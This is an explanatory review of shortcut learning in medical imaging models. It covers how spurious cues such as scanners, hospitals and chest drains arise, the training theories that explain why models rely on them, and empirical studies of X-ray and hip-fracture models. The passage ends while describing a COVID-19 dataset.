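# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in medical machine learning: why models give confident but wrong answers

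## What is shortcut learning?

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained AI models on knee X-rays and found that the models could predict, better than chance, whether patients avoided beer and whether they avoided refried beans. Knees show no sign of either habit. The models used other patterns in the images that correlated with diet, such as traces of the X-ray machine and the clinical site.

A machine-learning model predicts a label, such as a diagnosis, from an input such as an X-ray, a medical record or a written question. Any property of the input that the model can use for the prediction is a *cue*, whether or not it has medical meaning. Some cues are *stable features*, such as a visible sign of a disease that occurs with the disease in every hospital and every year. Other cues occur with the disease in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and this kind of association is called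 a *spurious correlation*. Shortcut learning means learning a decision rule, called a *shortcut*, that relies on a spurious correlation. The shortcut works on data like the training data but fails once the association changes.

Terminology varies across the literature. Some researchers write of "Clever Hans behavior" or "confounders", as *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes. In statistics, "spurious" has an older meaning that covers any correlation between two things that do not cause one another. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give an example that shows why this meaning is unsuitable here. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model could keep predicting one from the other indefinitely. Of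 the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed, only 12 relied on the causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation did not carry over to new data, which is also the complaint that matters most to a hospital about to buy a model.

### How developers train and test a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its many adjustable values, called parameters, turn the pixels of an image into a raw score. Scores on one side of a cut-off, the decision boundary, count as disease. A score's *margin* is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative when the answer is wrong. To train the model, developers collect thousands of images labelled with known diagnoses, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to bring the scores closer to the labels. This procedure doesn't specify what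 pneumonia looks like, so the model can learn any rule that predicts the labels from the images.

A model with enough parameters could memorise its training images, so good results on them are little evidence that it works on new ones. Developers therefore first split their collection at random. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual parts: a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set for use only at the end. In practice, teams reuse the same test set over many rounds of development, so its results come to overstate how well the model performs. Because the split is random, the test patients come from the same hospitals, scanners and years as the training patients. Such data are called *in-distribution*, while data that differ systematically from the training data are called *out-of-distribution*.

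Medical models are usually judged by their sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and their specificity, the share of patients without it whom the model clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, a model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity catches 90 of them and raises a false alarm for 180 of the other 900, so two out of three flags are wrong. Moving the cut-off improves one measure and worsens the other. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a single cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The knee models reached 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. These scores are poor by medical standards but remarkable given that the image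 cannot show whether a patient consumes either.

All of these numbers measure how often a model is right about patients like those in the test, not how it reaches its answers.

### Four kinds of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by which tests they pass. It illustrates this with a toy problem in which a small neural network has to tell pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

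Most possible rules fail even on the training pictures. For example, "answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel" fails because the moons have white pixels too. Other rules get the training pictures right but fail on new pictures from the same source. This is overfitting, where the rule depends on chance details of the training examples. An ordinary held-out test exposes it.

Other rules pass both the training and the in-distribution test. The toy problem has at least three: go by shape, go by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. As long as the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures, all of these rules score well, so the scores don't show which one the network learned. Shape is the *intended solution*, the rule people had in mind, and it keeps working when the pictures change. The other two are shortcuts. The network learned location,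 and when Geirhos and colleagues tested it on pictures without the location pattern, it did no better than random guessing.

Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location, so the network could not infer which rule its makers wanted, and it would be odd to call this a failure to learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this particular shortcut. An out-of-distribution test detects only shortcuts that rely on cues it changes. For example, testing on pictures with randomly sized objects would make the pixel-counting rule fail but would not affect the location rule.

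The classic example of such a test involved Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. An official commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. The horse was reacting to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps approached the right number. More correct answers would not have revealed this as long as every questioner was visible and knew the answer.

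In medicine, the closest equivalent to Pfungst's blinders is *external validation*, which means testing a model on patients from institutions that supplied no training data. It is still the exception. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies of foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Some of these are vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. The reviewers could confirm independent external validation in 173 of the studies (24.5%). Everyday use doesn't make up for the missing test because, as Castro and colleagues point out, new patients arrive without a confirmed diagnosis to check the model against.

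### How a spurious correlation gets into medical data

Confounding is one source of shortcuts. A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the input and the label. Suppose a hospital X-rays its intensive-care patients in bed with a portable machine, and everyone else in the radiology department. Pneumonia is more common in intensive care, and the portable images look different, perhaps because of an unusual angle or a caption in the corner. The look of a portable image therefore predicts pneumonia in this hospital's archive. In another hospital, where staff mostly use the portable machine for patients with broken hips, it may not predict pneumonia.

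The way patients are selected can also create shortcuts, though less obviously. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin cancer, where patients get a biopsy only if a first examination raises suspicion, so a dataset of biopsy results does not represent skin lesions in general. An invented example shows how this can create a correlation. Out of 1,000 lesions, 100 look irregular and 100 are on the face, with 10 in both groups. Cancer occurs only in the irregular lesions, and 30% of those are cancer regardless of location. Location is then uninformative, because 3% of lesions are cancer both on the face and elsewhere. Now suppose doctors biopsy every lesion that looks irregular, and also every lesion on the face, because patients want those removed anyway. The dataset will contain 100 facial lesions with 3 cancers and 90 other lesions with 27, so the cancer rate is 3% on the face and 30%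 elsewhere. A model that could detect irregularity perfectly would gain nothing from using location, but a model that detects it badly would gain a lot, and would then miss cancers on people's faces.

The third route is care the patient has already received. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays but not on those of patients who are still undiagnosed. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that a treatment device like this correlates with the disease label, so a network can learn the device as if it were a feature of the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists the chest drain among the documented cases. This is a form of *leakage*, in which the training input contains information that reveals the label and would not be available when the model is used.

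Medical records leak in the same way. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of sepsis, which the start of antibiotics can reveal. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model can perform because of leakage. Using 422,534 admissions, they predicted death in hospital from diagnostic billing codes alone and reached an AUC of 0.976. But staff finalise these codes after discharge, and the most informative ones included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, 37 had used such codes as inputs.

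### What does not count as a shortcut

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only if a model uses it. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) also distinguishes problems in the data from problems in the model, noting that even a "perfect" model, with no error on its training dataset, would reproduce the bias in that dataset, while a poorly trained model may work less well for some groups of patients even if the dataset is unbiased.

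Showing that a model has picked up a cue doesn't establish that it uses the cue to make its diagnosis. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, then tried to predict patients' ages from the models' internal representations. The predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean, so the models encoded age at least roughly. To find out whether age affected the diagnosis, the team trained many versions with more or less age information in them and checked whether the differences in error rates between young and old patients changed accordingly. For effusion they did, slightly, although patients with effusion were only three years older on average than patients without. In a second model,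 for skin conditions, the acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the rest, and the model encoded age strongly and varied a great deal in accuracy with age, but the test found no significant dependence. (The rank correlations were −0.22 for effusion and −0.18 for acne, so the two results are closer than the test's conclusions suggest.) The size of a correlation in the data is therefore a bad guide to whether a model relies on it.

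Shortcut errors also differ from random errors, which are scattered across cases. They are concentrated in cases where the cue appears without the disease, or the disease without the cue. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 80 of those 100 patients already have a chest drain. Another 10 patients have a drain for some other problem. The rule "drain means collapsed lung" is right 970 times, which is 97% accuracy, but it misses all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, the ones the model was supposed to help. This is why researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, which is zero in this example.

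Faulty labels can cause errors that look like shortcut learning. Castro and colleagues observe that if radiologists outline tumours in a particular way, a model will learn to reproduce their outlines rather than the true anatomy. The model has correctly learned what the labels taught it, so it needs better labels. A model can also fail at a new hospital without having learned a shortcut. Castro and colleagues describe a tumour model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients and then used with ordinary scanners on a younger population. It might do worse because the real signs of disease are harder to see or look different.

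### A hard case: the patient's age

Age predicts many diseases, though it is not a sign of disease, and doctors routinely take it into account. Is a model that does the same taking a shortcut?

Brown and colleagues think using a patient characteristic may be justified where it tracks risk among the patients the model will serve, as sex does for breast cancer, and that ignoring it may make the model worse. But a model that uses it may be wrong about atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer. Brown and colleagues therefore propose calling the characteristic's effect a shortcut when it affects fairness, which they define as equal performance across groups of patients, without considerably improving performance. They leave the user to decide what "considerably" means.

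In one experiment, the researchers dropped some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it, creating an age gap of 11.2 years between the sick and the healthy in the training set. The AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, but performance then differed by about 47% per decade of age. For models trained on patients with matched ages, which encoded age about equally well, the difference was 1.6% and the AUC was 0.883. Relying more on age therefore improved accuracy only slightly, and that gain depended on an age gap that the researchers had created and no other hospital would share.

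This suggests that a model can legitimately use age under two conditions. First, the relation between age and the disease has to hold among the patients on whom doctors will use the model, so somebody has to specify who those patients are. Bell and Wang found that researchers who demand generalisation rarely specify what a model should generalise to. Second, the model has to use age in addition to the evidence in the image, not in place of it. Brown and colleagues warn that a model may give age too much weight at the expense of more direct evidence, which amounts to stereotyping.

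There is arguably a third condition, which concerns the doctor more than the model. Suppose being old multiplies the odds of a disease by five. A model that includes this in its score is fine if the doctor treats the score as the final estimate. But if she thinks the score reflects only the image and adjusts for the patient's age herself, she counts age twice and gets odds five times too high.

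## Why does training favour the shortcut?

Training lowers the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the training labels. Training can produce a shortcut in two situations. In the first, the cue carries information about the label that the rest of the input lacks, so the best possible predictor for the training data uses it. In the second, the stable feature alone determines the label, but the model can still rely on a cue that adds no information.

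### When the cue adds information

Coloured MNIST is a standard test of shortcut learning in which a model classifies handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that recognised every digit would score only 75%. The digits are also coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one part of the training set and 80% in the other. When colour and shape disagree, colour is right more often, so the most accurate rule for the training data is to go by colour. In the test images, the colour matches the label only 10% of the time. In *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary network trained on this task scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, far worse than guessing. A network trained on grey versions of the same digits scored 73.0% in the test.

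A bigger model, a better training algorithm or more images of the same kind would not help here, because the shortcut is the best rule for the training data. The age gap that Brown and colleagues created in their X-ray data had the same effect, because age helped the model predict what the image left uncertain. To remove such a shortcut, developers have to change the data or add knowledge from another source.

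### When the stable feature is enough

Shortcuts are harder to explain when the image clearly shows the right answer. A common task with CelebA, a collection of 162,000 celebrity photographs, is to say whether a person's hair is blond, which anyone can see. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training photographs. The standard network that Pezeshki and colleagues trained was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, so it was using the person's sex. Radiology tasks come close to this when the label records what a radiologist saw on the same image.

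Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reduced the puzzle to a very small task. Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input of 300 numbers:

- The first number is 10z, where the cue z equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise.
- The second number is y itself, which makes it a perfect stable feature.
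- The other 298 numbers are random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

The model is linear, which means it multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score f(x). A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on everything else would give the right answer for every case in any hospital.

The researchers trained the model on 1,000 cases with gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. They used the log-loss (also called cross-entropy), which for a single case is

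log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))).

Here y·f(x) is the margin. The log-loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, and it keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, without reaching it.

The model got 100% of the training cases right, with a final loss of around one billionth. The researchers then reversed the correlation, so that z equalled y in only 10% of the test cases. Test accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model was right in about 90% of the test cases where the cue matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. A model that relied more on the stable feature than on the cue would have scored at least 50% in both groups.

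### Small weights and memorised exceptions

Training favours the shortcut partly because the model learns the cue first. The change in a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, and the weight then multiplies that input again, so a cue 10 times as large as the stable feature would have 100 times the effect on the score. Because the cue is wrong in a tenth of the cases, in the first step of training the scores change 80 times as much through the cue as through the stable feature.

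Later training doesn't correct this head start. Once a linear model gets every training case right, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss further. The weights therefore keep growing, and the model's output confidence grows with them, but the proportions between the weights settle down. Earlier mathematical work, on which Puli and colleagues build, showed that these proportions approach those of the *max-margin* solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give every training case a margin of at least 1.

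Measured this way, the cue is cheap. To produce a margin of 1, the stable feature needs a weight of 1, while the cue needs only 0.1, which is 0.01 when squared. The cue gets about 100 of the 1,000 cases wrong, though, and this is where the noise comes in. It's easiest to see in an invented version of the task with a single exception:

| Rule | Margin of the 999 ordinary cases | Margin of the exception | Sum of squared weights |
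|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 on the stable feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight 0.2 on the cue | 2 | −2 | 0.04 |
| Weight 0.2 on the cue, plus small weights on the noise | about 1.4 to 2.6 | 1 | 0.07 |

The weights in the last row are the exception's 298 noise values, each multiplied by the exception's label and by about 0.01. Together they add 3 to the exception's margin. The noise in the other cases is unrelated to these values, so their margins change only slightly and at random. Because the rule has memorised the exception, it gets every case right with only 7% of the penalty of the rule that avoids the shortcut.

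With more exceptions, the noise weights have to correct all of them at once, which requires a larger weight norm. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution still depends more on the cue than on the stable feature if fewer than a tenth of the cases are exceptions, the cue is large enough, and the number of inputs exceeds a constant times k·log(3n), for k exceptions among n cases. For 100 exceptions among 1,000 cases, that threshold is about 800 times the constant, so the theorem may not cover their own experiment with 300 inputs, although the experiment still shows the effect.

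The memorised corrections don't help with new patients, whose noise is different. When the cue contradicts a new patient's label, it outweighs the stable feature and the model's answer is usually wrong. The max-margin solution allows this because it only requires margins of at least 1 and lets them differ between cases. If all margins had to be equal, the model would have to rely on the stable feature alone, at least when there are fewer inputs than cases. Puli and colleagues base their proposed "margin-control" losses on this idea.

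### Simple cues crowd out complex ones

In the linear task, the cue and the stable feature are equally simple, and the cue's only advantage is its size. In practice, one feature may also need a more complicated decision boundary than the other. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this complexity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary. A boundary needs only one piece if all positive cases lie on one side, but four if positive and negative cases alternate in five bands. They built datasets with both simple and complex features, each sufficient on its own for perfect accuracy, and trained several types of network on them. They then shuffled the values of some features between cases to see which ones the networks had used.

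Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even on the size of the networks' scores. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Four standard image networks showed the same pattern on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero appeared with a car and a one with a truck. They used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to classify the photographs alone.

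This tendency is called *simplicity bias*, and it can reduce accuracy even on data like the training data. When the simple feature was 95% predictive and the complex ones were 100% predictive, the networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new cases. After the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks scored 100%, so they were able to learn the better rule and had enough examples to do so.

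Pezeshki and colleagues use *gradient starvation* to explain why a network that has learned a simple feature doesn't go on to learn the complex ones. Under log-loss, the influence of a training case on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is its margin, so it falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a model uses a chest drain to correctly classify an X-ray as showing a collapsed lung, that image has almost no further influence, and the model learns little from it about what a collapsed lung looks like. They compare this to a network that studies chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but afterwards training no longer pushes the network to learn chess.

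"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves that a dominant feature can suppress a network's learning of another, an effect it calls gradient starvation. The proof covers a network so wide that its output is roughly a linear function of its parameters, with two features that partly occur in the same cases. The stronger the dominant feature, the weaker the trained network's response to the other one. Starvation can happen without a spurious cue, and it can be useful when the dominant feature is reliable, because ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

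### Predictivity and availability

A cue can be easy to use because it is large or because it is simple. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease *availability* and distinguish it from *predictivity*, how often a feature indicates the right label. They generated data with a core feature that was 90% predictive and a shortcut that was less predictive but stronger in the input. They compared the trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent because the two features are correlated. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong, the networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and this excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

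They also derived an approximate formula for the trade-off in a wide two-layer network with ReLU, a common type of nonlinear unit. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's strength in the input and μ is the distance of each class's average from the boundary, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, 85% to μ = 1.04, and 60% to μ = 0.25. By this formula, if the core feature has 90% predictivity, the network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity once the shortcut is 1.24 times as strong as the core feature, and to one with 60% predictivity once it is about five times as strong.

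In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and a standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, the network relied less on the background when they made the bird larger or removed patches of background. If this carries over to X-rays, a scanner's characteristic contrast, which affects every pixel, is much more available than a small nodule.

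### Where the explanations disagree

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are almost unaffected by availability, and proved this for wide linear networks. Yet in Puli and colleagues' task, a linear model fails badly because the cue is 10 times as large as the stable feature. Noise inputs, which Hermann and colleagues did not include, probably explain the difference. Their inputs contained only the two features, and neither was perfectly predictive, so no set of weights could get every case right and the model could not memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues make the same point about an earlier theoretical paper, which concluded that linear models learn only the stable feature but assumed no noise inputs.

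Puli and colleagues and Shah and colleagues seem to contradict each other about margins because they are measuring different ones. Puli and colleagues blame the shortcut on a tendency to maximise the margin, while Shah and colleagues criticise networks for having a small one. Shah and colleagues mean how far the input would have to move to cross the boundary. The max-margin result for linear models concerns the features that the model assigns weights to, which in a deep network are the outputs of its hidden layers. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have the largest possible margin in its hidden layers and a small one in the input.

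Puli and colleagues also object to both rival theories. They argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and cannot explain why a model picks one linear feature over another. A key assumption in the proof of gradient starvation fails in their linear task, yet the remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from that theory, a penalty on large scores, works there too. These objections limit the theories but don't refute them. In the linear task, the log-loss formula still guarantees that cases that follow the cue lose their influence. The max-margin argument then explains why the model learns mostly noise from the exceptions.

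*Overparameterisation*, which many researchers have blamed for shortcut learning, isn't necessary for it. An overparameterised model has more parameters than training cases and can memorise them all, whereas the model in the linear task has 300 weights and 1,000 cases. It only needs enough spare inputs to memorise the exceptions. Even memorisation is unnecessary when exceptions are very rare. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a two-layer network that gets fresh data at every step.

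In their task, the correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ (the XOR function), so neither input is informative by itself. A third input, the cue, matches the label except in a small share λ of cases. The network learns the cue exponentially fast, and the cue then suppresses the growth of the XOR feature. After as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100% in cases where the cue matches the label and 0% in the exceptions. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

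When exceptions were more common, the simulated network eventually learned XOR using a separate group of neurons, although it also kept the cue. In a simplified model with one neuron, the XOR feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1−λ)·log((1−λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.40 for 10% exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. At these rates, learning the real sign takes roughly 30 times as long if one patient in a thousand contradicts the cue as it does if one in ten does.

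Longer training is not a general cure for shortcut learning. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied XOR-like data without a spurious cue and found that simplicity bias grew stronger late in training. Their experiments on images of digits placed above photographs also supported the idea that features from the middle of training transfer better to new tasks.

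Papers also disagree about how the randomness of training affects shortcut learning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves that gradient descent favours shortcuts when each step uses the whole training set, but favours the correct features when each step uses a small random batch. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learns the shortcut from random batches, though their proof needs batches so large that chance has little effect. Shah and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the 2026 paper's claim, because they trained with random batches, tried many combinations of batch size and other settings, and found that the networks still relied on the 95% feature alone.

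### Equally accurate models, different cues

All of these theories concern what training tends to produce. The accuracy test doesn't settle which rule a model learns, because rules based on different cues can pass it equally well, as the location and shape rules did for Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a development process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

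Puli and colleagues trained standard networks on CelebA with various settings, such as the size of the training steps. When they chose the settings by the usual measure, average accuracy across the two hair colours, the worst-group accuracy was 57.5%. When they chose them by the validation accuracy of the worst group, it was 72.8%, so choosing by the usual measure had missed better models. Both figures are averages of only two runs, which differed considerably.

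Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, found that the choice between cues is far from random. In their training images of simple objects, colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Three very different types of network all relied on colour, with little variation over ten random starting points. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size. The researchers estimate that far more settings of a network's parameters implement a simple cue than a complex one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple cue. Agreement between independently trained models is therefore weak evidence that they are using the right feature. Shah and colleagues likewise found that combining several networks into an ensemble did not make them use the complex features.

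### From small networks to medical models

Most of the proofs concern linear models or two-layer networks, and several assume infinite width or very small starting weights. Medical image models have dozens of layers and are often pretrained on other images. No theorem covers them, so the evidence that these ideas apply to medicine comes from experiments.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction that a spurious cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the stable feature. The network had to classify pictures of clothes, each paired with a second picture that predicted the label perfectly. When the second picture was an easy handwritten digit, the network's accuracy fell to 51% once the researchers blanked the digit out. When it was a harder photograph of a plane or a car, accuracy without it was still 99%. How easy a cue is to learn depends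 on the model. A white patch whose position gave away the label misled an ordinary network, but not one designed to be insensitive to position.

The same researchers trained a 121-layer network to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.94 when the sick patients had a chest drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. The network also reached its answer in fewer layers, on average, when the sick patients had drains (53, compared with 75), which is expected if the drain is the easier feature. However, the shortcut may not explain the whole gap in AUC, because patients with a drain may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see.

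Tissue images also provide evidence that networks learn a less predictive feature because it is easier. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied six kinds of images in which fine texture matters, including microscope slides of bowel tissue. Networks trained on them relied mostly on gradual changes in brightness, such as shading and camera effects. When the researchers removed these changes from the training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on data from the same source, though they chose how much to remove based on what worked best. This extends Shah and colleagues' finding to real images, since the networks could have learned the more predictive detail all along.

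Less is known about where in a deep network shortcut learning happens. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that it is spread throughout the network. Early layers mostly contribute by encoding the cue, and later layers by losing the stable feature. The pattern varied with the dataset and the type of network, so a repair that works on one medical model may not work on another.

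The biggest difference from the theory may be in the labels. Puli and colleagues assume that a stable feature determines the label perfectly, but an X-ray can be labelled "collapsed lung" because of a later scan, even if the collapse is too small to see on the X-ray. A chest drain then adds information that the rest of the image lacks, whereas it adds none when the collapse is obvious. A single model can therefore rely on the drain both when it adds information and when it doesn't, and changing the training procedure can remove only the second kind of reliance.

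## Which cues have medical imaging models relied on?

A cue is available in medical images if someone can predict the label from it. To show that a model uses the cue, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the model's answers change, or test the model on patients who have the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue. Harm to patients is even harder to establish. The best-known studies ran models on stored images, so they can show which patients a model would get wrong, but not whether a doctor would have followed its advice.

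### Hospitals, wards and scanners

Chest X-rays carry clear traces of the hospital that produced them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained to identify the source was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Some of the strongest evidence came from the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark the patient's left or right side.

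The hospital also predicted the diagnosis, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this difference was real, since most of Mount Sinai's images were of inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The difference also came partly from the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports, because it counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

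Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. On new patients from the two hospitals, its AUC was 0.931 overall, but 0.805 among the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among the NIH patients. The AUC compares pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The overall figure can be higher than both hospitals' figures because in nearly three quarters of the pairs, the sick patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so a model could rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the patients by hospital, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

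In Indiana, the same model scored 0.815, well below its internal test score. Models trained on only one of the two hospitals scored even lower there: 0.725 for the NIH model and 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model. So pooling the data did not obviously make the model worse at a new hospital, but it did inflate the internal test score, which greatly overstated how well the model would do elsewhere.

To isolate the effect of the hospital, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the two hospitals.

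| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on images from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a cue. The size of the loss in Indiana is much less certain, because only 39 of the images there had a pneumonia label. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest AUC there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819).

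Images from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). The researchers found out why only when they inspected the images by hand. The emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored those images with inverted colours, so air looked white. The researchers did not test whether a pneumonia model would use this difference, so the result shows only that the cue was available.

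In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a model's performance such cues could explain. They used 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of them labeled as showing a fracture, from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients. From the image alone, their models could predict the scanner (AUC 1.00), whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) and whether there was a fracture (0.78). Information about how the hospital had handled the patient, such as the scanner and the priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image. Adding the image did not improve the prediction.

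The researchers then compared the fracture images with increasingly similar images without a fracture. With randomly chosen controls, the image model's AUC was 0.77. It was 0.76 when the controls were matched for age and sex, and 0.67 when they were also matched for weight, pain and recent falls. When the researchers matched the scanner and other hospital variables too, the AUC fell to 0.52, which is no better than chance. The model would therefore not have helped a radiologist judge whether a particular patient, with particular symptoms and scanned on a particular machine, had a broken hip.

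The model was weak, though. To train many models quickly, the researchers shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels, ran them through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and compressed its output to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of these ten numbers. This procedure was almost certain to preserve traces of the scanner and may have discarded signs of the fracture. The training set also had only 572 fracture images.

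A better hip-fracture model, built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, did not have this problem. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with it, its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. The model located the hip joint, cropped the image around it and analysed the crop at a much higher resolution. It was also trained on about twice as many images, and a larger share of them showed fractures. The test was less strict because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, but the contrast suggests that a model relies less on the scanner if it can detect the fracture well.

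Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who treats the image model's score as independent of what she already knows about the patient, and so can count information such as age twice. Combining the score with the patient's details this way gave an AUC of 0.84. A model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86, so double counting lowered the AUC only slightly in this case.

### Datasets assembled from separate sources

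Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, X-rays of infected patients were scarce. Many developers took them from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so a model could predict the label from any consistent difference between the two collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images were the NIH's 112,120 X-rays from before the pandemic.

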